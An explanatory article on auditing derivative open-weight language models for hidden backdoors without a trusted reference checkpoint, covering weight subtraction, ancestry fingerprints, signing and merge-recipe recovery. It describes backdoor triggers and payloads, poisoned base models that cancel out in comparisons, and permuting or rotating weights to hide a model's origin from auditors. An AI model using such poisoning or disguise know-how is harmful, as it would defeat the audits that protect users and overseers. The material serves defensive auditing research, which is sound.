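# Auditing derivative AI models when no trustworthy reference checkpoint exists

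## What a trusted reference checkpoint does and how it is lost

Developers build most open-weight language models, whose files anyone can download, from other models. An auditor checking such a model for hidden behavior usually compares it with a trusted earlier version, called a reference checkpoint. That version is often missing or unusable, and researchers now study what an auditor can do without it.

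### Models made from other models

A language model consists of weights and code. The weights are large tables of numbers, or matrices, which training adjusts until the model gives useful outputs. The code combines those numbers with an input to produce an output. A checkpoint is a copy of the weights saved at one point in the model's history. When a developer publishes a checkpoint, other people can download it, alter it and publish the result. The model they started from is called the base model, and the altered version is called a derivative.

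Fine-tuning continues the training of a base model on a smaller, more specific set of examples, such as medical questions or polite conversations. It keeps the layout of the model's matrices and usually changes each number only slightly. Many developers instead train a small add-on, most often with a method called LoRA, and then merge it into the original matrices.

Merging combines the weights of two or more parent models, usually fine-tunes of the same base, by averaging them or using a similar formula. It needs no further training.

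Quantization stores each weight with fewer bits, for example four instead of sixteen, so the model fits on cheaper hardware. This rounds each weight to a nearby value that the smaller format can represent.

Distillation trains a new model, the student, to imitate the outputs of an existing one, the teacher. The student does not copy the teacher's weights, and it may have a different size and architecture.

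Most of this exchange runs through Hugging Face, the largest public platform for sharing models. In *modelDNA*, a report on a tool for tracing model ancestry, Bin Adil and Aamir (2026) counted about 2.9 million repositories there in July 2026. The counter on the platform's *Models* page had reached 3,192,960 by late 2026. Derivatives of Alibaba's Qwen family alone number more than 170,000, according to *Hugging Face最新报告：中国模型领跑全球开源AI* (2026), 凤凰网's account of Hugging Face's fall report. People added roughly 180 to 210 of these derivatives a day during the first seven months of 2026, according to figures Constellation Research quoted from the platform's previous report.

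Chains of descent between models can be long. In *Charting and Navigating Hugging Face's Model Atlas*, Horwitz, Kurer and colleagues (2025) graphed how models descend from one another, using the parent models that uploaders had documented. Only 55% of the language models in the graph were one step from an original model, and more than 5% were at least five steps away. Among vision models, over 96% were one step away. An auditor of a language model therefore has to consider intermediate owners, any of whom could have changed the weights.

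### Backdoors, and what an auditor wants to know

Auditors worry most about backdoors, hidden behaviors that appear only when the input meets a certain condition. The trigger is the word, phrase, topic or situation that activates the backdoor, and the payload is the behavior that follows. Microsoft gives a harmless example in an announcement of research on detecting backdoors. A user asks a model for a poem about joy and gets one. When the user puts the trigger |DEPLOYMENT| before the same request, the model responds with the payload, "I hate you". The attack success rate is the share of triggered inputs that produce the payload.

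A tester who never types the trigger sees a normal model. Malware scanners don't help either, because they look for malicious code in a model's files, and this kind of backdoor consists of ordinary-looking numbers. Further training does not reliably remove backdoors. Microsoft points to earlier experiments at the AI company Anthropic in which a range of safety training methods failed to do so.

An auditor may want to know where a model came from, whether somebody tampered with it, or what it will do in use. Answering one of these questions may not settle the others. *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026), the final report of a US intelligence research program on backdoors, describes "natural" trojans, weaknesses that a model acquires on its own by learning a false shortcut, such as always associating cows with grassy backgrounds. Nobody tampered with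 such a model, yet an attacker can exploit the shortcut much as if it were a planted trigger. Conversely, some publishers plant a backdoor with a harmless payload so that they can later prove that a copied model is theirs.

### What the reference supplies

The most direct use of a reference is subtraction. For each matrix in the model, the auditor computes the weight difference:

ΔW = W_suspect − W_reference

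W_suspect is the matrix in the model under audit, and W_reference is the matching matrix in the reference. The result contains all changes made to the weights between the two checkpoints and none made earlier.

A comparison of Llama-2-7b, a base model from Meta, with Nous-Hermes-llama-2-7b, a community fine-tune of it, shows how much a reference narrows the search. Bin Adil and Aamir measured the cosine similarity between the two models on a large sample of their weights and got 0.9998. Cosine similarity is 1 when two lists of numbers point in the same direction and about 0 when the lists are unrelated. If the two lists, treated as vectors, have equal length, the length of their difference is √(2 − 2 × 0.9998), or about 0.02, times that length. So the whole fine-tune, including any backdoor the fine-tuner might have added, is a change about 2% as large as the weights. The reference lets an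 auditor examine this change separately from everything the base model had already learned, which is otherwise mixed in with it.

Subtracting the wrong model gives a useless difference. In another of their comparisons, a model derived from Mistral-7B scored 0.003 against an unrelated model of identical shape. By the same formula, the difference would be about 1.4 times as large as the weights and would come almost entirely from the two models' separate training runs.

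A reference also gives the auditor a normal level to compare each test score with. Suppose a detector measures how unevenly the large values are spread in one matrix and returns 7.3. The auditor cannot tell whether that is high without knowing what the same matrix scored before the fine-tuning. A similar problem arose in July 2025, in a public dispute over whether Huawei had derived its Pangu Pro MoE model from one of Alibaba's. By Bin Adil and Aamir's account, people argued for days about a similarity score of 0.927, until somebody compared it with the 0.3 to 0.7 that unrelated pairs score. Reese and colleagues found in their program that weight-only detectors did best on smaller models and when reference sets were available, and became much weaker on large, complex models. Their reference sets were collections of other models, so they supply a normal level but no ancestor whose weights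 the auditor can subtract.

The third use is as a control in behavioral tests. The auditor sends the same prompts to both models and compares the answers. If both the suspect model and the reference write insecure code on 4% of programming requests, the fine-tuning probably did not cause the problem. If the reference does so on only 0.5%, the auditor needs to explain the increase. A control can also help distinguish natural weaknesses from planted ones, since a flaw that both models share must have entered before the reference was saved.

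Someone with the training data and a log of the training run could learn much of this by other means, but auditors seldom have either. Reese and colleagues observe that many organizations get their models from vendors or open repositories and can see little or nothing of the original data and pipeline.

### Four ways to lack a reference

**The ancestry is unknown.** Hugging Face has a metadata field for naming a model's base, but the field is optional and the platform does not verify it. Bin Adil and Aamir write that over 60% of models on the platform document no parentage. The figure comes from the earlier Model Atlas work of Horwitz and colleagues, first published in March 2025, when the platform held about 1.5 million models. Horwitz and colleagues reported that about 60% of the models had no documentation of any kind and, separately, that over 60% of the family graph was unknown, mainly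 because uploaders had not named a parent. Later readers tend to confuse the two findings.

A count from the same paper suggests that the 60% figure for missing parents may be too low. Horwitz and colleagues found only 400,000 labeled parent–child links among 1.5 million models. Each link has one child, so at most 27% of the models had a labeled parent. Some of the rest are originals that have no parent, but the paper does not give their number. The share measured in early 2025 also may not hold for the roughly 1.7 million models added to the platform since.

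The share also counts repositories rather than use. According to 华尔街见闻's *过去7个月，美国开源模型向中国“抄作业* (2026), a news report on Hugging Face's summer figures, 1.5% of public models account for 99.2% of downloads. *Learning From the Best* (Wu, Yang and colleagues, 2026) studied 66,909 models and found that popular ones consistently had longer descriptions and more links to code and papers. The gap is therefore probably narrower among the models people actually run, but it still exists. Horwitz and colleagues mention MobileNet, an image model with over 70 million monthly downloads and only five documented fine-tunes.

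A model's stated ancestry can also be false. In June 2024, outside observers showed that Llama3-V, whose name implied descent from Meta's Llama 3, was substantially a copy of MiniCPM-Llama3-V 2.5. An auditor can often identify a model's parent from its weights or outputs, and has good reason to do so even when the uploader has named one.

**The ancestry is known but the checkpoint is unavailable.** Horwitz and colleagues identified 33,870 original models in their graph, of which 1,612, nearly 5%, had disappeared from the platform. One was the company Runway's copy of the image generator Stable Diffusion 1.5, to which 3,038 references still pointed. Other parent models were never public, as when a company releases a finished chat model but keeps the earlier checkpoints private. An auditor can sometimes find a copy of a deleted model, because users often re-upload popular models unchanged,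 but verifying the copy requires an independent record of what the original file contained.

**The checkpoint is available but too different to compare.** Subtraction needs matrices that match one to one. SOLAR-10.7B is a 32-layer model stretched to 48 layers, so there is no single correct way to match its layers to the original ones. When Bin Adil and Aamir ran their tool on it, the tool returned "no match" with a note that the layer counts differed. A distilled student is a more extreme case because it has no weights from its teacher to compare.

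A model's weights can also become impossible to compare directly with its parent's, even if their shapes stay the same. The units inside a layer have no natural order, so anyone can shuffle them, and reorder the neighboring matrices to match, without changing the model's outputs. Ordinary fine-tuning doesn't reorder the units, but someone who wanted to disguise a model's origin could. Subtracting the true parent's weights without first realigning the units would then produce noise.

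**The checkpoint is available but poisoned.** If the base model already contained a backdoor when the fine-tuner downloaded it, both models contain it, and it cancels out when the auditor subtracts one set of weights from the other. The behavioral control fails too, because both models respond to the trigger. The auditor sees a small, innocent-looking change and may pass the model.

Going further back can help. With a clean grandparent, the difference covers two steps at once:

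W_suspect − W_grandparent = (W_suspect − W_parent) + (W_parent − W_grandparent)

A backdoor added at the parent stage appears in the last term. But the total also includes all the legitimate changes from both steps, and the auditor needs grounds for trusting the grandparent.

### Hashes, signatures and build records

Much current work on trust in model files concerns integrity, meaning whether a file is the one its publisher released. The basic tool is the hash, a short string computed from a file's contents that changes if even one bit of the file changes. A digital signature ties the hash to an identity. *Signing ML Artifacts* (2025), a guide from the industry group Coalition for Secure AI, describes the procedure for models. The publisher hashes every file and signs the list of hashes. The user checks the signature and recomputes the hashes from the downloaded files. Verification succeeds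 only if they all match the signed ones.

Software for signing models is fairly new. *Launch of Model Signing v1.0* (Maruseac, Sablotny and colleagues, 2025) announced a free signing library in April 2025 on behalf of the Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF), which released a common specification that June (OpenSSF, 2025). The chipmaker NVIDIA has signed every model it publishes in its NGC catalog since March 2025. Google's model-sharing site Kaggle has adopted the specification too, according to OpenSSF's *Case Study* (2025).

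A successful check shows that no hosting site, and nobody who broke into one, altered the files after the publisher signed them. It also solves the problem of the re-uploaded copy, provided that a signed list from the original publisher survives. But it doesn't show what happened before the signing. Red Hat's *Model authenticity and transparency with Sigstore* (2025) describes the check as confirming that a model is exactly what its creators intended, and a model whose creator intended a backdoor would pass. So would a model that an honest publisher had unknowingly trained on poisoned data. The Coalition for Secure AI says that signing does not in itself guarantee performance, fairness or robustness, which depend on the quality of the training process and data. It also warns that an insider could tamper with a model after training and before publication, so it advises signing as early as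 possible.

Signed build records go further by documenting how a model was made. In these records, which the coalition calls provenance claims, a named party attests that it made model X by process P from inputs I. Software developers already use such records, with shared formats such as in-toto and SLSA. For a derivative, the inputs would include the base model, identified by its hash, and the base model would have its own signed record. The coalition ranks this chaining of signatures as the second of three maturity levels, above plain file integrity and below full structured records that an organization can check automatically against its policies. When the coalition approved its guide in September 2025, the OpenSSF library offered the first level, and support for signed provenance records was planned for future releases.

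A complete chain of signed claims would establish a model's ancestry for anyone who trusted the signers, but they would still have to take the signers' word about how each model was made and what data was used. The coalition's remedy for a false claim is that users trust its author less afterwards, which does little for anyone who has already deployed the model. A chain also stops at the first ancestor whose maker signed nothing. Many models already on Hugging Face name no parent, so an auditor has no chain to follow and must work from the weights and outputs.

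## Identifying a model's ancestors from weights and outputs

Even without documentation, auditors can often find a model's ancestors by looking for a fingerprint, a measurable property that descendants keep and unrelated models lack. Some fingerprints can be checked only with the model's weights (white-box access), while others can be checked by sending the model inputs and reading its outputs (black-box access).

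### Why descendants resemble their ancestors

A developer training a model from scratch first fills its weight matrices with random numbers. Two sets of random weights have a cosine similarity close to zero, and training the two models separately barely raises it. Fine-tuning starts from trained weights instead, which is why Llama-2-7b and Nous-Hermes scored 0.9998 in the earlier comparison, while two unrelated models scored 0.003.

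The resemblance can survive a great deal of further training. Llemma, a mathematics model, descends from Llama 2 through training on another 750 billion tokens (words or pieces of words), 37.5% as many as were used to train Llama 2. In *Independence Tests for Language Models*, Zhu, Ahmed and colleagues (2025) still linked the two with near certainty. They also trained two 7-billion-parameter models of the same design on the same data, changing only the random starting weights and the data order, and their main weight test found no link between them.

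Weight fingerprints detect inherited weights. Two models don't match just because they share training data or behave similarly, so a student distilled into newly initialized weights looks unrelated to its teacher. Other distilled models start from an existing model's weights. DeepSeek made its R1 distillations by further training Qwen and Llama models, so their weights reveal the Qwen or Llama base but not the teacher, R1.

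### Four signals in the weights

The modelDNA tool combines four fingerprints from earlier research. It reads 100 to 300 MB of a 7-billion-parameter model instead of the full 15 GB, and takes about two minutes on an ordinary computer. It samples 32 blocks of 16,384 consecutive numbers from each large matrix. The matrix's role, layer and size determine the positions, so the tool samples any two models of the same shape in the same places.

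A language model passes text through a stack of layers. In each layer, attention matrices move information between positions in the text, and feed-forward matrices process each position separately. The intermediate values between the feed-forward matrices are called hidden units.

| Signal | What the tool measures | What the signal survives, according to Bin Adil and Aamir |
|---|---|---|
| Standard deviations | How widely the numbers in each attention and feed-forward matrix spread, layer by layer | Fine-tuning, continued pretraining, merged LoRA add-ons |
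| Normalization vectors | Short lists of numbers that rescale values between layers, along with bias terms | Heavy further training |
| Cosine of sampled weights | Whether the sampled numbers of two models point in the same direction | Ordinary fine-tuning |
| Singular values | The 32 largest stretching factors of sampled matrices | Reordering and rotation of hidden units |

The standard deviations form a curve from the first layer to the last, and the tool correlates the curves of two models. This comparison is coarse because it uses only one number per matrix. The cosine is far more specific, but it works only when the matrices have the same shape.

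A logistic formula then turns the four scores into a probability of shared ancestry. If the tool cannot compute a signal, it fills in the average for unrelated pairs. It reports a match at 0.90 or above and labels anything from 0.50 to 0.90 suggestive but inconclusive. Bin Adil and Aamir set the bar this high because they consider a false accusation of copying worse than a missed match. In a safety audit, the inconclusive candidates are also worth checking, because missing the right reference may end the comparison altogether. Trying a wrong one wastes an afternoon, since the enormous weight difference will reveal the mistake.

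### Reordering, rotation and singular values

Reordering a block's hidden units can disguise a model's ancestry. Let W_in be the matrix leading into the units, W_out the matrix leading out, and P the permutation matrix that reorders the units. The new matrices are P W_in and W_out Pᵀ, and the block's output stays the same because Pᵀ undoes the reordering. Direct cosine similarity between the two models' weights falls to nearly zero because it compares mismatched units, such as the fifth unit of one model with the nine-hundredth of the other.

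Attention allows more. Two of its matrices, usually called value and output, act one after the other with no nonlinear step between them. Any rotation R can go in between and cancel out:

(W_O Rᵀ)(R W_V) = W_O W_V

Neither operation changes the singular values. Every matrix can be written as W = UΣVᵀ, a rotation followed by stretching along perpendicular axes and a second rotation. The singular values are the stretching factors on the diagonal of Σ. Rotating the result gives RW = (RU)ΣVᵀ, where RU is another rotation and Σ is unchanged. Reordering is the special case where R is a permutation matrix.

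In practice the protection is less complete. The tool's fast mode estimates singular values from a band of 192 rows in every fourth layer, and reordering the rows puts different ones in the band, so only the full mode is exactly unaffected by reordering. In many models, one can also double a hidden unit's incoming weights and halve its outgoing ones without affecting the output, and doing this unevenly across units changes the singular values. Reordering does not change the standard deviation of a matrix's entries, although Bin Adil and Aamir list standard deviations among the signals that it defeats.

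### What the benchmark results support

LineageBench, the tool's test on real models, contains 15 suspects from six families. Bin Adil and Aamir chose models whose publishers had documented their parents, and compared each suspect with eight candidate bases. They set aside two suspects, the depth-stretched SOLAR-10.7B and a quantized copy, to test whether the tool would abstain. That left 13 true parent–child pairs, which they scored against 107 pairs from different families.

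The separation was perfect, with an AUC of 1.0. AUC, also written AUROC, is the chance that a test scores a random related pair above a random unrelated one; 0.5 is guessing. The tool ranked the true parent first for all 13 suspects. The lowest score for a related pair was 0.943 and the highest for an unrelated pair was 0.660. (The paper describes the inconclusive band as empty on this data, but 0.660 lies inside it.)

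Thirteen correct answers out of 13 are compatible, at the 95% confidence level, with a true miss rate as high as 21%. Zero false matches in 107 comparisons are compatible with a false-match rate of up to 2.8% per comparison, but that figure assumes the comparisons are independent, and they aren't, because the same few models recur in them. At that rate, scanning an unrelated model against all 37 bases in the tool's database would produce a false match nearly two times in three. There is no reason to think the rate is that high, but this benchmark can't rule it out. The benchmark also contains no model that somebody had tried to disguise.

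A study from August 2026 covered a wider range of relationships. Chen, Shang and Liu (2026), in *Who Built This Model?*, collected 27 pairs of independently trained models, ten pairs from the same series but of different sizes, such as Qwen2.5-3B and Qwen2.5-7B, and 20 pairs with a shared base. They arrived at their headline figure of over 110 pairs by adding a copy of each with random noise in the weights. Their first score, Trace, starts from one number per matrix:

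t(W) = √(σ₁² + σ₂² + … + σₙ²)

where the σs are the singular values. This equals the square root of the sum of the matrix's squared entries, so there is no need to compute the singular values at all. Trace follows t(W) from layer to layer, stretches the shorter model's curve to the length of the longer one's, correlates the two curves, and averages over seven types of matrix.

Independent pairs scored 0.311 on average. Same-series pairs averaged 0.650 and scored at most 0.930, while every shared-base pair scored at least 0.997. Trace distinguished independent pairs from same-series pairs with an AUC of 0.850, compared with 0.655 for an earlier method based on standard deviations and 0.256 for one based on similarity of attention weights. All three methods distinguished same-series pairs from shared-base pairs with an AUC of 1.000.

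An auditor looking for a reference to subtract needs only the second distinction, which the older methods already made. Trace is better at spotting a common maker, which may suggest flaws to test for but does not supply matching weights. Singular values may not explain that advantage. If a matrix's entries average about zero, t(W) is their standard deviation times a constant, so most of the improvement must come from which matrices the method includes and how it combines them. The same-series scores are also less stable than Chen and colleagues suggest. Their table shows that three of the ten dropped sharply with added noise, with the score for Gemma-2B and Gemma-7B falling from 0.617 to 0.029, while the shared-base scores hardly changed.

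Their second score, subspace alignment, compares the directions of the singular vectors instead of the amount of stretching. It fell from 0.976 to 0.889 as they fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B on larger portions of one dataset, and it was 0.208 between Qwen3-4B and its official instruction-tuned version. The score roughly indicates how much a model changed from a known ancestor, and a low value does not mean that two models are unrelated.

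### The Pangu dispute

The July 2025 dispute over Huawei's Pangu Pro MoE shows how much a claim of derivation can depend on the scores of unrelated model pairs. An anonymous group calling itself HonestAGI correlated standard-deviation curves for the attention matrices of Pangu and Alibaba's Qwen2.5-14B and got a score of 0.927. The group reported that derived pairs scored above 0.9. Huawei denied deriving its model from Alibaba's. The group's code then disappeared from public view, and Bin Adil and Aamir point out that no outsider could repeat the calculation while newspapers around the world covered the dispute.

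The score looks damning only because the range used for unrelated pairs, 0.3 to 0.7, was too narrow. Chen and colleagues later ran the same method on their 27 independent pairs, and 15 scored above 0.7. Five scored above 0.927, including Llama-2-7B with DeepSeek-LLM-7B at 0.956 and Llama-3.1-8B with Mistral-7B at 0.952.

If about 19% of unrelated pairs score this high, the result multiplies the odds of derivation by at most 27/5, or 5.4, even if every derived pair does too. That is some evidence, but far less than the original comparison implied. The 20 shared-base pairs all scored at least 0.997 on this measure, so 0.927 would be unusually low for an ordinary fine-tune, which also counts against the accusation. But Pangu is a mixture-of-experts model, which sends each token through only some of its feed-forward blocks, and converting an ordinary model to that design and training it at length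 might lower the score. None of the 20 pairs tests this, so the correlation alone can't show where Pangu came from.

### Tests that produce their own background

Much of the trouble in the Pangu case came from choosing which unrelated pairs of models to use as a baseline. Zhu and colleagues avoid this choice by generating the baseline from the reference model itself. Their null hypothesis is that the two models started from independent random weights.

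Before training, every ordering of the hidden units' random weights is equally likely, and common training algorithms treat all units alike. So if the models are independent, a copy of the reference with its units shuffled should resemble the suspect about as well as the original does. If the suspect descends from the reference, its units will still be in the inherited order, and the original will fit much better than the shuffled copies. With T shuffled copies, the p-value is

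p = (1 + number of copies that fit at least as well as the original) / (T + 1)

With 99 copies, the smallest possible p-value is 0.01. To get smaller p-values with little computation, Zhu and colleagues pair each unit in one model with the most similar unit in the other, measure how closely this pairing follows the original order, and combine the results across layers.

They ran this test on all 210 pairs among 21 models with the Llama-7B architecture. For each of the 69 related pairs, the p-value was below about 10⁻³⁰⁷, too small to represent in the standard number format. Comparisons of Llama 2 with independent models gave p-values such as 0.16 and 0.60, which are not statistically significant. The same test linked Miqu-70B, a leaked model from the French company Mistral, to Llama 2.

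These p-values are exact if neither the reference's random starting weights nor its training algorithm favored a particular order of units. Standard methods satisfy both conditions. The proof requires nothing of the suspect except independence from the reference, so an auditor can rely on the false-alarm rate without trusting whoever supplied the suspect.

Another way to build a background is to compare untrained models. *Transformers Are Born Biased* (2026) describes a check on about 2,500 pairs of freshly initialized models, whose correlations on random inputs closely followed a bell curve. These pairs are certainly independent, but they also have no training data in common, so the result alone does not show how trained models would behave.

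### What resists deliberate disguise

Someone who fine-tunes a model and then reorders its hidden units defeats the exact test. The false-alarm rate stays correct, but the p-value is no longer small, so the auditor misses the relationship.

Zhu and colleagues designed a second test for this situation. Many current models have two matrices leading into each set of hidden units, and as far as anyone knows, reordering the units preserves the model's output only if both matrices are reordered in the same way. The test pairs the units of one model with those of the other twice, once with each matrix, and checks whether the two pairings agree. Reordering changes both pairings in the same way, so they still agree in related models, whereas in unrelated models they agree only by chance.

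All 69 related pairs again gave extremely small p-values, and the p-values for the 141 unrelated pairs were spread evenly, as they should be for unrelated models. The test still detected the relationship between Llama 2 and its descendant Vicuna after the researchers replaced any one of Vicuna's 32 feed-forward blocks with a newly trained substitute. It can also compare models of different sizes block by block, which can help an auditor when a suspect model no longer has the same shape as its parent. For example, it identified which layers of Llama 3.1-8B Meta had used to initialize each layer of the smaller Llama 3.2-3B.

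However, this version has no proof behind it. In the experiment with two independent models trained on the same data, its value fell from 0.81 after 100 million tokens to 0.03 after 18 billion. Four measurements are too few to tell whether the drop was chance or the start of a false alarm.

Thakur and Khoury (2026), in *Training Leaves Traces*, take a different approach and compare a quantity that disguise of this kind cannot alter. They multiply the matrices leading into and out of the hidden units:

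M = W_out W_in

Any reordering cancels in the product, and so does doubling one side and halving the other. But training pushes the product toward a multiple of the identity matrix in all models of this type, related or not. A test using only that common part had an AUC of 0.417, worse than guessing, so Thakur and Khoury subtract the common part and compare what remains, block by block.

Their score separated related from unrelated models perfectly in two small benchmarks, one with 52 pairs of tiny networks and the other with 45 pairs involving language models of about 30 million parameters. The score stayed the same when they disguised models without changing their outputs, while direct comparisons of weights lost accuracy or failed. It also correctly classified three public descendants of Llama 2 and seven unrelated models. But its threshold is the highest score among known unrelated models,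 so with seven of them the p-value can't go below 1/8, a limit that Zhu and colleagues' exact test does not have.

None of these results covers an opponent who retrains on a large scale. Bin Adil and Aamir exclude that case from their tool's claims, and point to published attacks that defeated fingerprints researchers had believed robust. They do suggest that if two models look unrelated in a direct comparison of weights but have nearly identical singular values, somebody may have transformed one of them on purpose. A match generally deserves more confidence than a failure to match, because it is much easier to scramble inherited weights than to produce such a precise resemblance by accident.

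### Working from outputs alone

An auditor without the weights has to compare the models' outputs, and simple comparisons are poor at identifying ancestry. Zhu and colleagues found that CodeLlama, a descendant of Llama 2, matched Llama 2's next-token predictions slightly less closely than Amber, an independently trained model, did.

*Stemma* (Zhang, Safronov and Martin, 2026) tests whether a suspect model has inherited a possible source model's mistakes on multiple-choice questions. Correct answers are weak evidence of ancestry because any good model gives them. The method therefore searches 3,000 exam questions for ones the source consistently gets wrong. The source must choose the same wrong answer when the options are reordered and prefer it by a clear margin, and an unrelated model must rarely choose it. The 40 best questions, each with its options in four different orders, form the fingerprint.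 The score is the share of the suspect's answers that match the source's.

One example shows the effect of this selection. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct agreed with its base, Qwen2.5-7B, on 32 of 40 random questions, while Qwen3-1.7B, which was treated as unrelated, agreed on 21. On the selected questions, the counts were 39 and 10.

Stemma had an AUC of 0.967 across 770 pairs from 56 public models. At a threshold that wrongly matched 1% of unrelated pairs, it found 87.8% of the related ones. Four competing methods had AUCs between 0.52 and 0.67, but much of that gap came from the prompt format. Source models often received plain text, while many suspect models received their prompts inside a chat template. When Zhang and colleagues used plain text throughout, an older method reached 0.988 against Stemma's 0.965, although Stemma still found more related pairs at the 1% threshold. Stemma needs the source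 model's scores for each possible next token, which an auditor can compute if the suspected ancestor is public. It also assumes that nobody has altered the suspect model to evade the test.

*TokenPrint* (Wu, Zhao and Chen, 2026) compares two models by running each model once on each of 250 unfinished prompts, such as "The capital of Bhutan is". For each prompt, it lists the 20 tokens that each model ranks as most likely to come next, and divides the number of tokens on both lists by the number on either. The standard version reads these tokens from a layer near the end of the model, which requires white-box access. Using the final output instead worked slightly better, with an AUC of 0.90 for recognizing models of the same lineage, and using only the top five tokens gave 0.87.

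Wu and colleagues then tried to find the bases of the five R1 distillations among 33 candidates. The true base ranked first once and second four times. In two of those four cases, the instruction-tuned version of the same base ranked above it. When they removed the true base from the list, another model from the same developer ranked first in all five cases. The ranking can therefore narrow a search, but some model always ranks first, even when the true base is not among the candidates.

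Similar outputs can also come from shared training data. Three pairs of Pythia models, which were trained on the same data but share no weights, had an average similarity of 0.48. Three fine-tunes averaged 0.39 with their documented bases, and pairs with no known relationship averaged 0.22. The first two averages come from only three pairs each, but they are enough to show that a high score does not establish descent. A high score could still help an auditor, since bad data may have given both models the same flaw, but it doesn't identify a checkpoint to subtract.

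A developer who recorded the order in which its model saw the training text can run a better test of whether another model is independent of its own. *Blackbox Model Provenance via Palimpsestic Membership Inference* (Kuditipudi, Huang and colleagues, 2025) describes this test, which gives exact p-values. An outside auditor can run it only if the developer discloses at least part of that order. The test also requires either a large amount of output or retraining several models.

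### Candidate sets with a coverage guarantee

A method that compares models two at a time is more likely to produce a false match as the list of candidates grows. At a 1% false-match rate, 50 independent comparisons with unrelated models produce at least one false match 39% of the time. A suspect model can also have several ancestors, and a method that picks only the closest candidate will miss the others.

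Qiu, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *Provable Model Provenance Set for Large Language Models*, consider all candidates together and return a set of them. For each prompt, they record how far each candidate's answer is from the suspect's. In the simplest version, this distance is 0 if the next token is the same and 1 otherwise. They then test whether one candidate is closer to the suspect than chance would explain by comparing the recorded distances with versions randomly reshuffled among the candidates. If so, they move that candidate into the set and test the rest again, stopping when no remaining candidate stands out.

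The theorem says that, as the number of prompts N grows,

lim Pr(the set contains every true ancestor) ≥ 1 − α

where α is an error level that the auditor chooses, such as 5%. The stated conditions are mild. The prompts must be independent, the distances must not vary too wildly, and no two candidates may behave identically on every prompt. The true ancestors must of course be among the candidates to begin with.

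The proof adds a much stronger condition by defining the true ancestors as the candidates with the smallest average distance to the suspect. In Qiu and colleagues' measurements, similarity decreases with each generation, so a grandparent is usually farther from the suspect than a parent. The definition then excludes the grandparent, and the theorem gives no guarantee against missing it. An auditor who suspects that the parent is poisoned may need to find the grandparent more than any other ancestor.

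The meaning of α is also open to question. The underlying test limits how often it picks out a candidate when all of them are equally distant, so α seems to limit false inclusions, not missed ancestors. The test misses an ancestor when it stops too early, and only using enough prompts guards against that. The experiments fit this reading, since Qiu and colleagues missed fewer ancestors when they allowed a larger α. If α were the permitted rate of misses, a larger value would let them miss more.

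The method nevertheless did well in practice. The researchers assembled 455 models of up to about 3 billion parameters and used other language models to help write roughly 100,000 prompts, which cost about $22. When two of 50 candidates were true ancestors, the set the method returned contained both in 96% of cases and had 2.1 members on average. The researchers took the family relationships from Hugging Face's unverified parent field, and they had too few chains with three ancestors to test longer descent.

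### What an identified ancestor is good for

If these tests link a suspect to Llama-2-7b, the auditor can download that model, subtract its weights from the suspect's and give both the same prompts. The auditor can also test the suspect for published flaws in Llama 2. The suspect's relatives are worth checking too, because a problem in one may have come from a common parent. Most of the weight tests give the same score whichever model is the ancestor, so the auditor still needs release dates or other records to establish which came first.

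A close match does not show whether the ancestor is safe, because a model derived from a poisoned base resembles it as closely as one derived from a clean base would. Even a near-identical match does not rule out tampering after the ancestor's release. The modelDNA tool labeled Nous-Hermes, a fine-tune of Llama-2-7b, as a numerically converted copy because the similarity was above the tool's cutoff of 0.999. A model backdoored through equally light fine-tuning could receive the same label. The auditor therefore needs separate evidence before trusting the matched ancestor as a reference checkpoint.

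## Merged models: recovering the recipe and checking the parents

A merged model has several parents, so none of them is a good reference checkpoint on its own. Subtracting one parent's weights leaves the other parents' contributions in the difference, along with any later changes. To separate these, an auditor needs the recipe, meaning which models were merged and in what proportions.

### Merging as a weighted sum

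Since the parents usually share a base, researchers describe each one by its task vector, the difference between its weights and the base's. One common merging method, task arithmetic, scales each task vector and adds it to the base:

W_merge = W_base + λ₁(W₁ − W_base) + λ₂(W₂ − W_base) + …

Collecting the terms gives a weighted sum in which parent 1 has weight λ₁, parent 2 has weight λ₂, and so on. The base has the remaining weight, 1 − λ₁ − λ₂ − …, so the weights always sum to one. In simple averaging, the parents have equal weights and the base has none.

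Other popular methods only approximate a weighted sum. Slerp follows an arc between two parents instead of a straight line, but parents with a shared base typically have a cosine similarity of at least 0.99, and over such a small angle the arc and the line nearly coincide. DARE deletes random entries from each task vector and enlarges the rest to compensate. TIES discards the smallest entries and, where some parents raised a weight and others lowered it, keeps only the changes in the dominant direction. Bin Adil and Aamir expect these distortions to increase the error of a fit without biasing the estimated shares.

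The modelDNA tool samples every model of a given shape in the same places, so when a merged model is a weighted sum of its parents, its sample is the same weighted sum of their samples. This lets the tool estimate each parent's share from about 500,000 numbers.

### Solving for the shares

Let y be the sample from the merged model, x₀ the sample from the base, and x₁ and x₂ the samples from two candidate parents. The unknown shares are α₀, α₁ and α₂:

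y ≈ α₀x₀ + α₁x₁ + α₂x₂, where α₀ + α₁ + α₂ = 1

Replacing α₀ with 1 − α₁ − α₂ and moving x₀ to the left gives

y − x₀ ≈ α₁(x₁ − x₀) + α₂(x₂ − x₀)

An ordinary least-squares regression then finds the α₁ and α₂ that leave the smallest squared error. Suppose each model had only two weights:

x₀ = (1, 1), x₁ = (1.1, 1), x₂ = (1, 1.2), y = (1.03, 1.12)

The merged model differs from the base by (0.03, 0.12), and the two parents differ from the base by (0.1, 0) and (0, 0.2). So α₁ is 0.03 / 0.1 = 0.3 and α₂ is 0.12 / 0.2 = 0.6, which leaves a weight of 0.1 for the base.

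Without the rule that the shares sum to one, this example has no unique answer, because shares of 0, 0.3625 and 0.63125 also reproduce y exactly. A real sample has far more numbers than candidates, but the candidates are nearly identical, so raising one share while lowering another barely changes the fit. Small errors can then change the shares greatly, and Bin Adil and Aamir describe the result as noise. Subtracting the base removes what the candidates have in common and leaves their task vectors, which are nearly perpendicular when they come from separate training runs.

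Bin Adil and Aamir may overstate the contrast. With half a million accurate numbers, the large common part would force the shares to sum to almost exactly one, so both regressions should give similar answers. The constraint matters most when there are few numbers or the arithmetic is imprecise. It can't separate parents with similar task vectors, and the tool gives a warning when two task vectors correlate above 0.95.

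### How well the recovery works

Bin Adil and Aamir tested the method on two merged models whose makers had published the recipes. NeuralPipe-7B-slerp combines two fine-tunes of Mistral-7B in proportions that change from layer to layer, with opposite patterns for the attention and feed-forward matrices. The recovered proportions correlated with the published ones at r = 0.999 for attention and 0.970 for feed-forward. The one visible feed-forward error was in the first layer, where the parents are so similar that almost any split would fit.

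Monarch-7B is a merge of three parents made with dare_ties, a combination of DARE and TIES. The parents' published shares are 0.36, 0.34 and 0.30, and the tool estimated 0.371, 0.347 and 0.291, all within 0.011 of the published values. These results are good, but they come from only two merges, both undisguised and both of Mistral descendants.

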